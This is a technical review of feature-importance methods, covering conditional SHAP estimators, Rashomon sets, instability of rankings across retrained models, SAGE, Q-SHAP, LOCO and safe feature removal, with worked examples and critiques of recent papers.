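A conditional coalition value can be calculated by averaging the predictions for all training rows that match the explained row on the known features, but this fails for continuous features because exact matches are rare. If every value in the explained row is unique, the row matches only itself once any feature is known. The first feature to become known then gets all the credit in every order, and averaging over the orders gives all the features the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this.

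Practical methods therefore use similar rows or make assumptions about the distribution. One group of methods draws plausible values for the unknown features, runs the model on the completed rows and averages the predictions. Aas and colleagues propose three ways to draw the values:

- **Gaussian:** assume that all the features are jointly normal, and calculate the conditional distribution from their means and covariances. In the two-feature example, the analyst would draw x₁ from a normal distribution with mean 0.9x₂ and variance 0.19.
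- **Copula:** do the same after the normal transformation used for conditional permutation. This allows skewed columns but still assumes a simple form of dependence.
- **Empirical:** take the unknown values from real training rows, and give more weight to rows that resemble the explained row on the known features.

The empirical method gives a training row at distance D the weight exp(−D²/2σ²), where the analyst chooses σ. If σ is small, only the closest rows count and the average is noisy. As σ becomes very large, the weights become equal and the result is marginal SHAP. Close matches become scarce as more features are known, so Aas and colleagues suggest the empirical method for coalitions of up to three features and the Gaussian or copula method for larger ones.

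More flexible methods learn the conditional distributions from the data. One uses decision trees, and another uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate realistic rows.

Regression can estimate the conditional average without drawing values for the unknown features. The analyst trains a second model to predict the first model's output from the known features alone, using squared error, which the conditional average minimizes. In the two-feature example, regressing the output on x₂ gives a slope of 0.9 and so the correct coalition value, 0.9x₂.

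Separate regression trains one regression model for every coalition except the empty and full ones, so 10 features require 1,022 models. Surrogate regression trains a single model for all coalitions. It copies each row once per coalition, blanks out the unknown features and adds columns that mark which ones are missing.

Zhou and colleagues instead fit a small tree to the model's predictions, with a simple regression in each leaf. At each split on an unknown feature, another model uses the known features to estimate the probability of each branch. Path-dependent TreeSHAP would weight each branch by the share of training rows that followed it, regardless of the known values.

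### How accurate the estimates are

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), by Olsen and colleagues, found that methods assuming a distribution do best when the data follow it. Otherwise, it recommends a generative method or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. Separate regressions were usually the most accurate, but using neural networks for them would have meant training thousands of networks, which would have taken too long.

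TabPFN removes this obstacle because it is a pretrained network that takes a training table as input and predicts without further training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN versions 2 and 2.5 to estimate conditional SHAP values for other models.

Their simulation has eight normally distributed features. The correlation between neighbouring features is 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and it weakens with distance. The target combines curved effects with interactions. They fitted a smooth model to 1,000 rows and explained its predictions for 250 others, for which they could calculate the true conditional values.

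The Gaussian method and its relatives had the lowest errors when the features were normally distributed, as expected, but did notably worse when they were not. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods and also beat the generative methods at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. It did less well when the model being explained was a random forest, whose predictions change in steps.

The true SHAP values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen instead scored each method by the squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated coalition value, averaged over all test rows and coalitions. Even perfect estimates would not score zero, because a few known features cannot fully determine the prediction. The score is still useful for comparing methods because the true conditional averages have the lowest expected score. In the table, "marginal" is the method that assumes the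 features are independent.

| Dataset | Features | Average correlation | Model explained | Marginal | Best earlier method | Best TabPFN version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numeric features only | 7 | 0.89 | smooth | 8.68 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | 0.89 | smooth | 9.14 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | linear | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
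| Adult income | 14 | 0.06 | CatBoost | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

The marginal method has by far the largest relative error on the abalone data, where the features are most strongly correlated. These errors measure only how far marginal values are from conditional ones, so they are not evidence that marginal SHAP describes the model poorly.

On the wine data, TabPFN's error was 82% higher than that of separate random forests and not much below that of the marginal method. Olsen and Christensen say that where TabPFN is not the best method, it is only marginally worse, which is fair for the income data but not for the wine data. On the diabetes data, separate linear regressions almost matched TabPFN and took two seconds instead of 12 minutes.

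TabPFN saved the most time on the larger problems. On the abalone data with all features, it took about four minutes, compared with roughly 12 hours for the best earlier method. On the income data, it took three days instead of 35, and a faster setting took 11 hours with nearly the same error. TabPFN ran on a GPU and the earlier methods on a CPU, so part of the difference comes from the hardware.

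Using TabPFN as a single surrogate model worked less well. When the researchers only marked the unknown features as missing, the errors were among the largest of all methods, probably because few of the tables used in pretraining had entire columns missing. Adding examples with missing columns to the input table helped considerably.

### Scoring correlated features as a group

Treating correlated features as one player can reduce the difference between marginal and conditional SHAP. In the model that outputs x₁, the group of x₁ and x₂ gets x₁ under both definitions. The two definitions agree on group values for any model if the features in different groups are independent, because knowing the values in some groups then doesn't change the distribution of the others. Grouping also reduces the computation, since 20 features in five groups form only 32 coalitions.

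A group's SHAP value can differ from the sum of its features' SHAP values. Suppose a model outputs 60 if a patient has a high thermometer reading, reports feeling hot and has a cough, and outputs 0 otherwise. For a patient with all three, compared with a patient who has none, each feature gets a SHAP value of 20, so the two signs of fever total 40. If those two signs form one group and the cough forms another, each group gets 30, because the prediction changes only once both groups are known.

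The Owen value divides a group's score among its members. Like the Shapley value, it averages over orders of arrival, but it includes only those in which each group's members arrive consecutively. In the example, the cough comes last in half of these orders, so it gets 30. Each sign of fever comes last in a quarter of them and gets 15. In *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, Filom and colleagues describe the Owen value as one way to bridge the gap between marginal and conditional SHAP. Another is the two-step Shapley value, which first gives each member its Shapley value within the group alone, then splits the rest of the group's score equally.

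Dividing a group's score among its members with the Owen value requires coalitions in which only some members are known, so the analyst must again choose between marginal and conditional values for the others. For the Boston regression, a joint score for TAX and RAD would probably cancel most of the 448, but the marginal Owen values of the two features could still be very large and opposite in sign. The analyst also has to choose the groups, and in many datasets moderate correlations connect nearly all the features, so no division makes the groups independent.

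## Redundant features and rankings that change on retraining

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are exact copies, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is always twice their value. The models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ all predict the target perfectly, so no test data can separate them. Their importance scores still differ (SHAP here means marginal SHAP):

| Model | Permutation importance: x₁ | x₂ | Total | Mean absolute SHAP: x₁ | x₂ | Total |
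|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 2x₂ | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

The SHAP total stays at 1.60 because the SHAP values for each row must add up to the same prediction. Permutation importance depends on the square of the coefficient, so its total falls to 4.

The difference grows with more copies. If a model spreads the coefficient of 2 evenly over ten copies, each copy has a permutation importance of 0.08, and the ten scores add up to only 0.8. An independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5 scores 0.5 and ranks first. It also ranks first by SHAP, with 0.40 against 0.16 for each copy, but the copies' SHAP scores still add up to 1.60. SHAP preserves this total only if the copies push the prediction in the same direction. The model 3x₁ − x₂ also predicts perfectly, but its mean absolute SHAP values are 2.39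 and 0.80, which add up to 3.19.

Conditional permutation gives both copies zero in all of these models, and conditional SHAP gives each copy 0.80.

### The Rashomon set

In Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher and colleagues use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models in a chosen class F whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model:

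R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance (shuffled error divided by original error) in the set.

The ratio is defined only when the original error is non-zero, so suppose the target in the two-copies example also contains unpredictable noise with variance 1. Among the models that split the coefficient of 2 between the copies without using negative coefficients, reliance on each copy ranges from 1, which means the model ignores that copy, to 9. If the analyst shuffles both columns together, the ratio is exactly 9 for every one of these models, so they all depend on the pair even though a good model can ignore either one of the columns.

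The range depends on the class of models and on ε. If the class allowed coefficients of any size, the upper end would be infinite, because 100x₁ − 98x₂ predicts just as well. If the two features instead have a correlation of 0.9 and true coefficients of 1 each, the best linear model without x₁ has an error 0.19 higher than the best model with it. An ε of 0.2 includes the model without x₁ and puts the lower end of the range at 1, but an ε of 0.1 excludes that model.

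Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They could not inspect the model, so they studied a flexible class of models that predicted its scores from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one accurate model in their class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

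A separate range for each feature doesn't show how the features trade off. In the two-copies example, both ranges run from 1 to 9, but no good model has a reliance of 9 on both copies or 1 on both. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps this information by recording each model's reliance on all the features as a single point.

The main obstacle is finding all the good models. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every good tree of limited size and computes the range of importance from that list. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can also list the whole set for generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, but can only sample it for neural networks. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) cites a way to find the range for random forests, but reports that existing importance scores computed over a Rashomon set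 are unstable. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends the approach to data in which some relevant variables are unrecorded.

A moderate number of models may be enough to approximate the feature ranking from a much larger set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares rankings from the best tree, the best 100 and at least 10,000, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On a bank dataset, the best tree's ranking had a τ of −0.22 with the ranking from the largest set, while the ranking from 100 trees had a τ of 0.64. On a diabetes dataset, the figures were 0.71 and 0.89.

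Two tools show the results to analysts. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) plots the range for regressions that use few features. In one test, feature 599 replaced feature 600 among the most often selected features, and their similar scores suggested they were nearly interchangeable. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) describes a dashboard for software that trains many models automatically. The dashboard shows one model's top three features beside the three that most near-optimal models rank highest.

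### An impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of collinear (strongly correlated) features cannot have all of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

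The two copies show why. A complete ranking has to put one copy first, for example x₁. If the ranking is stable, x₁ also comes first for the model 2x₂. But that model gives x₂ the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to it.

The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, the model class contains one model that scores the first feature higher and another that scores the second higher. The theorem holds for any training method and any type of score. The researchers verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Lean also revealed two contradictions in their original assumptions for their other results.

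The Rashomon property holds if the two features are interchangeable in the data and the class contains, for every model, a version with the two features swapped. The swapped model has the same loss, but the two features exchange importance scores. Correlation alone is not enough. In data on 32,581 LendingClub loans, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their ranking never became unstable because age contributed about three times as much.

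Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unequal the scores of two equally useful features can be in a single model. These estimates need further assumptions, which differ between types of model:

| Model | Further assumptions | Higher score divided by lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | Scores are proportional to split counts, and the feature chosen first keeps a fixed advantage | 1/(1 − ρ²) |
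| Lasso | The model keeps one feature from each correlated group | Infinite |
| Random forest | Trees train independently and use both features equally often on average | Approaches 1 as trees are added |
| Neural network | Training makes one feature dominant, and the random starting weights determine which | No general formula |

The Lean proof shows that the formula for boosting follows from its assumptions, but not that XGBoost satisfies them. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratio of split counts was 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 at depth 3 and 1.9 at depth 6. The result for random forests rests on an informal argument.

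In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), the same researchers argue that the first feature has an advantage because, once a tree has split on one of two correlated features, the remaining errors slightly favour that feature in later trees. A simple calculation suggests the opposite. If the target is x₁ + x₂, the correlation is 0.9 and the first step subtracts 0.1x₁, the remaining error has a covariance of 1.80 with x₁ and 1.81 with x₂, so the next step should use x₂.

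The experimental evidence comes from a single ensemble of about 15,000 trees, whose feature rankings were less reproducible than averages over separately trained models with the same total number of trees. But the single ensemble also predicted worse, and its rankings were less reproducible even when the features were uncorrelated, so overfitting may account for part of the difference.

### How often the order changes

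Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. On each one, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds and calculated each feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the same rows. They then compared the two values in every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. They called a pair unstable if its order differed from the majority order in more than 10% of the models, meaning at least three of the 20, and a dataset unstable if it had at least one such pair.

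By this criterion, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and a single unstable pair makes a dataset count as unstable. That pair can be anywhere in the ranking. The survey therefore did not measure how often the most important feature changes, although the paper's introduction claims that this feature changes in 68% of the datasets.

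The researchers call 68% a lower bound because 20 models often miss a borderline pair. They give a 32% chance of detecting a pair whose true rate of disagreement is 10%, and a 60% chance if the true rate is 15%. But errors also occur in the other direction, because a pair with a true rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of counting as unstable. A table with hundreds of such pairs would almost certainly be included in the 68%.

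A closer study of one dataset used 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 breast tumour samples. Two of the features, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their SHAP order changed between XGBoost models 48% of the time. Of all 435 feature pairs, 41% were unstable under TreeSHAP and 91% under permutation importance. Most of these features probably have permutation scores close to zero because each has near-copies, so small random differences can reverse their order.

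Neural networks were less stable than XGBoost, and 87% of their pairs were unstable under Kernel SHAP. Sampling error explains little of this instability. When the researchers explained a single network 20 times with different background rows, 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 rows and 4% with 200.

### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose gives up completeness:

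1. Train about 25 models that differ only in their random seed.
2. Compute mean absolute SHAP for each model on the same rows.
3. Average each feature's score over the models.
4. For each pair of features, divide the average difference between their scores by its standard error. If the result is between −1.96 and 1.96, report a tie.

Different seeds must produce different models, so the analyst has to turn on row or column sampling in XGBoost. By default, XGBoost uses all rows and columns for every tree and trains the same model whatever the seed. The short code example in the paper keeps these defaults, so it would average 25 identical models.

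In simulations, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features changed order to below 1%. Real pairs can need many more. To keep the rate below 5%, the number of models must be at least

M = 2.71 σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the average difference between the two scores and σ is its standard deviation across models. The 25 models are enough if Δ is at least a third of σ. For worst perimeter and worst area it is only 0.15σ, which calls for about 120 models. With 25, their order still changed 30% of the time. The researchers report a rate of zero with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so there was probably just one average to compute.

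Training and explaining 25 models takes about 25 times as much computation as one. A staged version starts with five models and adds more only for doubtful pairs. The researchers estimate that it needs about 12 models on average. Analysts who already train many models to choose settings such as tree depth need less extra computation.

The paper on first-mover bias tests a more elaborate version, which trains 200 XGBoost models with varied settings, discards the inaccurate ones and averages up to 30 that rely on different features. The table shows the average rank correlation between feature rankings from repeated runs.

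| Data | One tuned model | Average over 30 seeds | Average over varied models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast tumours | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

On the linear data, changing the seed was enough. The elaborate version took 3.2 times as long as tuning a single model, and averaging over 30 seeds took 5.4 times as long. The low figure for one tuned model on the tumour data is partly due to the tuning, because each run could end up with different settings.

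The averaged scores do not describe any one of the models. However, SHAP values are additive, so averaging the signed values for each row, using the same background data, gives exactly the SHAP values of a model that averages the predictions. A bank that used this averaged model would have scores that are more stable and faithful to the model in use.

Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the models share. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) simulated a target equal to X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and three other features that have no effect on it. X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.8 with each useless feature. Each useless feature therefore has a covariance of 1.6 with the target, compared with 1.5 for each useful one. A random forest's impurity score, which is similar to gain, was higher for the useless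 features even when averaged over 1,000 simulated datasets.

Their remedy is to reweight the rows during training, before the forest evaluates a split on a feature, so that the feature is nearly uncorrelated with the others. In their simulations, this consistently improved the importance scores of random forests and neural networks, but strong reweighting reduces the effective sample size and can make predictions less accurate.

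### Keeping one feature per cluster

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to remove redundant features before training. In a scikit-learn documentation example that uses the same tumour data, a random forest predicts about 97% of test cases correctly, yet none of the features appears important when permuted. The example clusters the features by their Spearman correlations, which compare ranks instead of values, and keeps one feature from each cluster. The analyst chooses how similar features must be to share a cluster.

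If two features are exact copies, dropping one does not change the predictions, and the remaining column gets a permutation importance of 8 and a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.60. If their correlation is 0.9, dropping one loses some information. Which feature to keep is largely arbitrary, so the analyst should report the whole cluster. Otherwise, a reader may conclude that the dropped features are unimportant.

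Clustering requires only one new model, whereas averaging requires about 25. But the new model makes different predictions, so the analyst cannot use its scores to explain a model already in use. To explain the existing model, the analyst can keep every feature and score each cluster as a unit. In the two-copies example, the two copies, scored together, have a permutation importance of 8 and a mean absolute SHAP of 1.60 in every perfect linear model.

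### Is instability a fault of the score?

The scores for 2x₁ and 2x₂ are both correct because the two models use different columns. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) likewise says that differences in scores between retrained models may reflect real differences in behaviour instead of noise from the explanation method. Caraker and colleagues also say that the problem lies in explaining a single boosted model, not in SHAP itself. On this view, a change in the ranking means that the data do not determine which feature a good model should use.

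Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, instead treat stability as a requirement for a good explanation. They argue that recording temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor counts as important, and that scores should change little when retraining barely affects the predictions. Their reliability index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the scores before and after such a change. A method that gave every feature the same score in every model would get a perfect 1, so the index is useful only alongside a check that the scores describe the model. Sengupta and colleagues present it as a complement to such checks.

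Retraining can change the reason a lender gives for refusing a loan, although different importance scores from other models do not make the deciding model's scores wrong. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues with five correlated income features, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants had a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Reporting income as a single reason would avoid many of these changes.

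A scientist who wants to learn about the data has more reason to worry, because a single model's ranking can hide that another feature would have done just as well. Agreement between retrained models does not rule this out. With row and column sampling switched off, 50 XGBoost models with different seeds all gave the same ranking. With each model trained on a different 80% of the rows instead, 45 pairs of features were unstable. A stability check should therefore vary the training rows as well as the seed.

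## Importance for accuracy, influence on output and causal effect

Permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP can rank features differently even when the features are independent and the analyst computes both scores exactly. Permutation importance measures how much a feature contributes to correct predictions, whereas mean absolute SHAP measures how far the feature moves the output, whether or not that makes the prediction more accurate.

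A linear model with independent features shows the difference. Suppose the model gives feature j the coefficient β_j, but the true coefficient is b_j. Under squared loss, the permutation importance is then

PI_j = 2β_j b_j Var(x_j)

This equals the earlier formula, 2β_j² Var(x_j), only if the model's coefficient is correct. Mean absolute SHAP is |β_j| times the feature's average distance from its mean, whatever the true coefficient is. The table shows three normally distributed features with variance 1.

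| Feature | True coefficient | Model's coefficient | Permutation importance | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.72 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks feature A first because A changes the model's output most. Permutation importance ranks feature B first because the model gives A twice its true effect. Feature C is pure noise, so shuffling it does not reduce accuracy on average, although it still changes the predictions.

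The rankings can differ for a perfect model too, because squared loss gives extra weight to large effects. Suppose one yes-or-no feature adds 10 to the target for half of all patients, and another adds 100 for 1% of them. The features' mean absolute SHAP values are 5 and 1.98, but their permutation importances are 50 and 198. With absolute error instead, the permutation importances would also be 5 and 1.98.

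### A model trained on noise

Overfitting produces many features like C, which have a permutation importance of about zero on test data but show an effect in SHAP importance, as Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter on permutation importance explains. An earlier version of the chapter, *Feature Importance*, describes a support vector machine, a type of model that can fit flexible curves, trained on 200 rows with 50 random features and an unrelated random target. Its mean absolute error was 0.29 on the training data but 0.82 on test data, slightly worse than the 0.78 from always predicting the mean. The model's predictions had to vary from row to row to fit the training data so closely. The SHAP values add up to that variation, so they could not all be close to zero.

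The calculation is easier for a linear regression trained on the same kind of noise. If all 50 features and the target are independent with a variance of 1, the fitted coefficients have a standard deviation of about 0.08 by chance alone. The mean absolute SHAP value then averages about 0.05 per feature, and predictions for new rows have a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 1 for the target. Yet the expected permutation importance of every feature on test data is exactly zero, because every true coefficient is zero. On the training data, permutation importance averages about 0.014 per feature.

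Computing SHAP on test rows does not solve the problem. mlr3book's *Model Interpretation* notes that the choice between training and test data matters less for methods based only on predictions, such as Shapley values. In the regression example, mean absolute SHAP would be about 0.05 on either set. Loecher (2023) reports in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* that SHAP values in these models are biased towards high-entropy features, such as those with many distinct values. To reduce this bias, Loecher shrinks the scores using sample splitting, which also helps to detect overfitting to individual features.

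The SHAP values still describe the overfitted model correctly. If a bank used such a model, noise would affect who got a loan. When features are independent, a large mean absolute SHAP value combined with a permutation importance near zero on test data is therefore a useful warning sign of overfitting.

### SAGE: Shapley values for accuracy

The Shapley formula can also divide a model's accuracy among its features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, call their version SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). The value of a coalition S is the reduction in average loss from knowing its features:

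v(S) = E[ L(f_∅, Y) ] − E[ L(f_S(X_S), Y) ]

Here L is the loss, Y is the true outcome, f_∅ is the model's average prediction and f_S(X_S) is its average prediction given the features in S. Putting these values into the Shapley formula gives one score per feature. The scores add up to the reduction in loss from using the model's predictions instead of always giving its average prediction. Calculating SHAP values for each row's loss instead of its prediction, then averaging them without taking absolute values, gives the same scores.

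In Model A of the Fever and Cough example, knowing either symptom alone reduces the squared error by 400 and knowing both reduces it by 1,200, so SAGE assigns each symptom an importance of 600. In Model B, it assigns 600 to Fever and 825 to Cough. SAGE splits the interaction between the symptoms, while permutation importance counts it in full for both.

For a linear model with independent features, the SAGE value is (2β_j b_j − β_j²) Var(x_j), which is 0 for feature A, 0.81 for B and −0.25 for C. A's value of 0 means that replacing every value of A with the average would not change the model's accuracy, even though A's permutation importance is 1.00. Shuffling gives the model wrong values of A, and its predictions respond too strongly to them. A positive permutation importance therefore does not prove that a feature improves accuracy.

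The difference between the scores for noise comes from the use of true outcomes, not from the Shapley formula. If SAGE were calculated with the model's own predictions instead of the true outcomes, C would get +0.25 rather than −0.25. Covert and colleagues call this kind of score "function sensitivity". Under squared error, this score matches SAGE if the model is the best possible predictor.

The SAGE algorithm uses permutation sampling, but it draws a new random row for each feature ordering and records changes in the loss instead of the prediction. In the researchers' experiments, it needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than calculating separate SHAP values for each row's loss. SAGE's definition uses conditional distributions, but in practice the algorithm fills in unknown features from the marginal distribution, so it too runs the model on unrealistic rows when features are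 correlated.

To test whether the scores reflect predictive power, Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of random feature subsets from five datasets. They then correlated each model's performance with the total importance of its features. On a bank marketing dataset, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance. The two differed by at most about 0.003 across the datasets, so SAGE had almost no advantage in this test. The comparison did not include mean absolute SHAP.

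### Q-SHAP: dividing R² in boosted trees

SAGE estimates its scores by sampling. For boosted trees, Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, present software that divides R² among the features without sampling. The method, Q-SHAP, expands the squared error of a coalition's prediction m_S:

(y − m_S)² = y² − 2y m_S + m_S²

The first term is the same for every coalition, so only the other two affect the scores. For a single tree, feature j gets

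φ_j = (1/Q) Σ_i (2y_i T₁,ij − T₂,ij)

where Q is the total squared deviation of the outcomes from their mean. T₁,ij is the feature's path-dependent SHAP value for row i, and T₂,ij is the corresponding Shapley value for the squared prediction. The second takes more work because squaring a sum over leaves produces a term for every pair of leaves.

Q-SHAP handles a boosted model one tree at a time, which avoids the pairs of leaves from different trees that boosting would otherwise add. For each tree, it replaces y with the error left by the earlier trees and divides the tree's improvement on that error among the features. The scores still add up to the model's R².

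However, this shortcut makes the scores depend on the order of the trees when features are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are exact copies with a variance of 1, the target is x₁ + x₂, the first tree contributes x₁ and the second contributes x₂. The first tree reduces the squared error from 4 to 1 and the second reduces it from 1 to 0. By the Q-SHAP formula, x₁ gets 0.75 of the R² and x₂ gets 0.25, although the finished model treats them identically. (Real trees would only approximate these straight lines.)

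The 2026 version adds a faster algorithm for the symmetric trees that CatBoost builds by default. Rows that reach the same leaf of such a tree have the same T₁ and T₂, so the software calculates them once per leaf. In simulations with 100 features and 100 trees, the new algorithm was 26.5 to 590.9 times as fast as the original Q-SHAP. Increasing the number of rows from 1,000 to 100,000 raised the running time only from about 0.09 to 0.14 seconds. The software still uses the general algorithm for the trees that XGBoost and LightGBM usually build.

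Jiang and colleagues also explain a small XGBoost model of Californian house prices, which has an R² of 0.765. Median income contributes 0.466 to that total, proximity to the ocean 0.115, longitude 0.067 and latitude 0.059. They calculated these scores on the rows used for training, so any overfitting would count as explained variance.

### Shapley values or LOCO?

Shapley values can also divide the accuracy of the best possible predictor among its features, as *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) discusses. The value of a set of features is then the accuracy of a model fitted to those features alone. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of its LOCO scores (the rise in error from leaving it out) over models with different sets of features.

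Verdinelli and Wasserman reject the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlation. Suppose the target depends only on X₁, with coefficient β, where X₁ has variance 1, but the table contains d exact copies of X₁. LOCO gives X₁ a score of zero, and its Shapley value is β²/d, which is also close to zero if there are many copies. If the target's formula uses only the other copies, X₁ can get a large Shapley value without appearing in the formula. Nobody can tell from the data which copy the formula uses, so they would call the importance of X₁ impossible to estimate rather than small.

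Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values are much more complicated than LOCO (leave out covariates) and take much more computation, but offer little that LOCO does not. Accurate estimates can require refitting the model thousands of times, and many of the refitted models predict poorly. A Shapley value of 7.2 has no simple meaning, whereas a LOCO score of 7.2 means that dropping the feature increases prediction error by 7.2.

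Their preferred score divides LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In the earlier linear example with a correlation of 0.9, this gives 0.19β²/0.19 = β², the same as without correlation. In one of their simulations, standard random forests underestimated this score more as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to its residuals corrected this.

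*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) defends the Shapley approach on the grounds that LOCO scores do not add up to the model's total accuracy when features are dependent. If the target is 2x₁, with a variance of 4, and x₂ is a copy of x₁, both LOCO scores are zero, although the two features together explain all the variance. Their Shapley values are 2 each. Shapley values are more useful for dividing up the explained variance, while LOCO scores show whether one column is worth collecting when the others are available.

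### Permutation importance as a check on SHAP

In *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*, Wang, Mao and colleagues at Amazon propose using permutation importance to choose between SHAP methods. They trained LightGBM models to predict which of 1,470 employees in a public IBM dataset had left their jobs. They treat the permutation ranking on test data as the ground truth and compare it with rankings from path-dependent and interventional TreeSHAP. The analyst keeps the variant that agrees better, then computes SHAP values for more rows until its overlap with the permutation ranking stops changing. This procedure selects the variant and sample size without changing the SHAP formula.

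Satisfaction with the work environment ranked second by permutation importance, third by interventional SHAP and only 27th by path-dependent SHAP. But the overall evidence for the interventional variant was weak, because its top ten shared four features with the permutation top ten, compared with three for the path-dependent variant. Wang and colleagues attribute the low path-dependent rank to correlations between dissatisfaction and three job roles, but those correlations were only about 0.01. Permutation importance, the supposed ground truth, also ranked the employee number tenth, even though it is just an identifier.

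The larger problem is that a correct SHAP ranking can disagree with permutation importance. In the linear example, SHAP ranks A above B because A moves the output more, but under this check, that ranking would count against SHAP. A better reason to choose the interventional variant is that path-dependent values can change with the order of a tree's splits.

### Is a feature with a small SHAP value safe to drop?

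Many analysts discard features with a small mean absolute SHAP value. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can remove a feature the function depends on, even if the feature's SHAP value is exactly zero for every real row. Their counterexample has two features whose values lie on a ring. The function clearly depends on the first feature, but that feature's marginal SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring. They used a linear program to choose function values off the ring that cancel the feature's effect on the ring.

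A smaller example works the same way. A hospital has four equally busy wards, two in each building. A model uses the ward and the building to predict how many days a patient will stay.

| Ward | Real building | Prediction | Prediction with the other building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | North | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | South | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | South | 12 | 4 |

The average prediction is 10. For a patient in ward 1, knowing only the ward gives an average of 12, because marginal SHAP fills in each building half the time. Knowing only the building gives 10, and knowing both gives 8. The ward therefore adds 2 if it comes first and −2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0. The building's SHAP value is −2. The ward's contributions also cancel for the other wards, so the ward's mean absolute SHAP is 0 and the building's is 2.

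An analyst who dropped the ward would lose all the useful information, because both buildings have the same average stay. The analyst could have avoided this mistake by checking permutation importance, which is 24 for the ward under squared loss if the predictions for real patients are correct.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature is safe to drop if its SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that shuffling the columns independently could produce. In the hospital example, the ward's SHAP value is 4 for a hypothetical patient in ward 1 of the South building, which shows that the model uses the ward. In practice, they recommend shuffling each column separately and using the shuffled table both as the background data and as the rows to explain. This raises the ward's mean absolute SHAP value from 0 to 2.

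Scores are rarely exactly zero in practice, but there is also a proven bound for small scores. Suppose the model has d features and its output lies between 0 and 1. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is at most ε, some function that does not use the feature matches the model with a mean squared difference below d²ε. A similar bound holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, even if it estimates the true SHAP values poorly.

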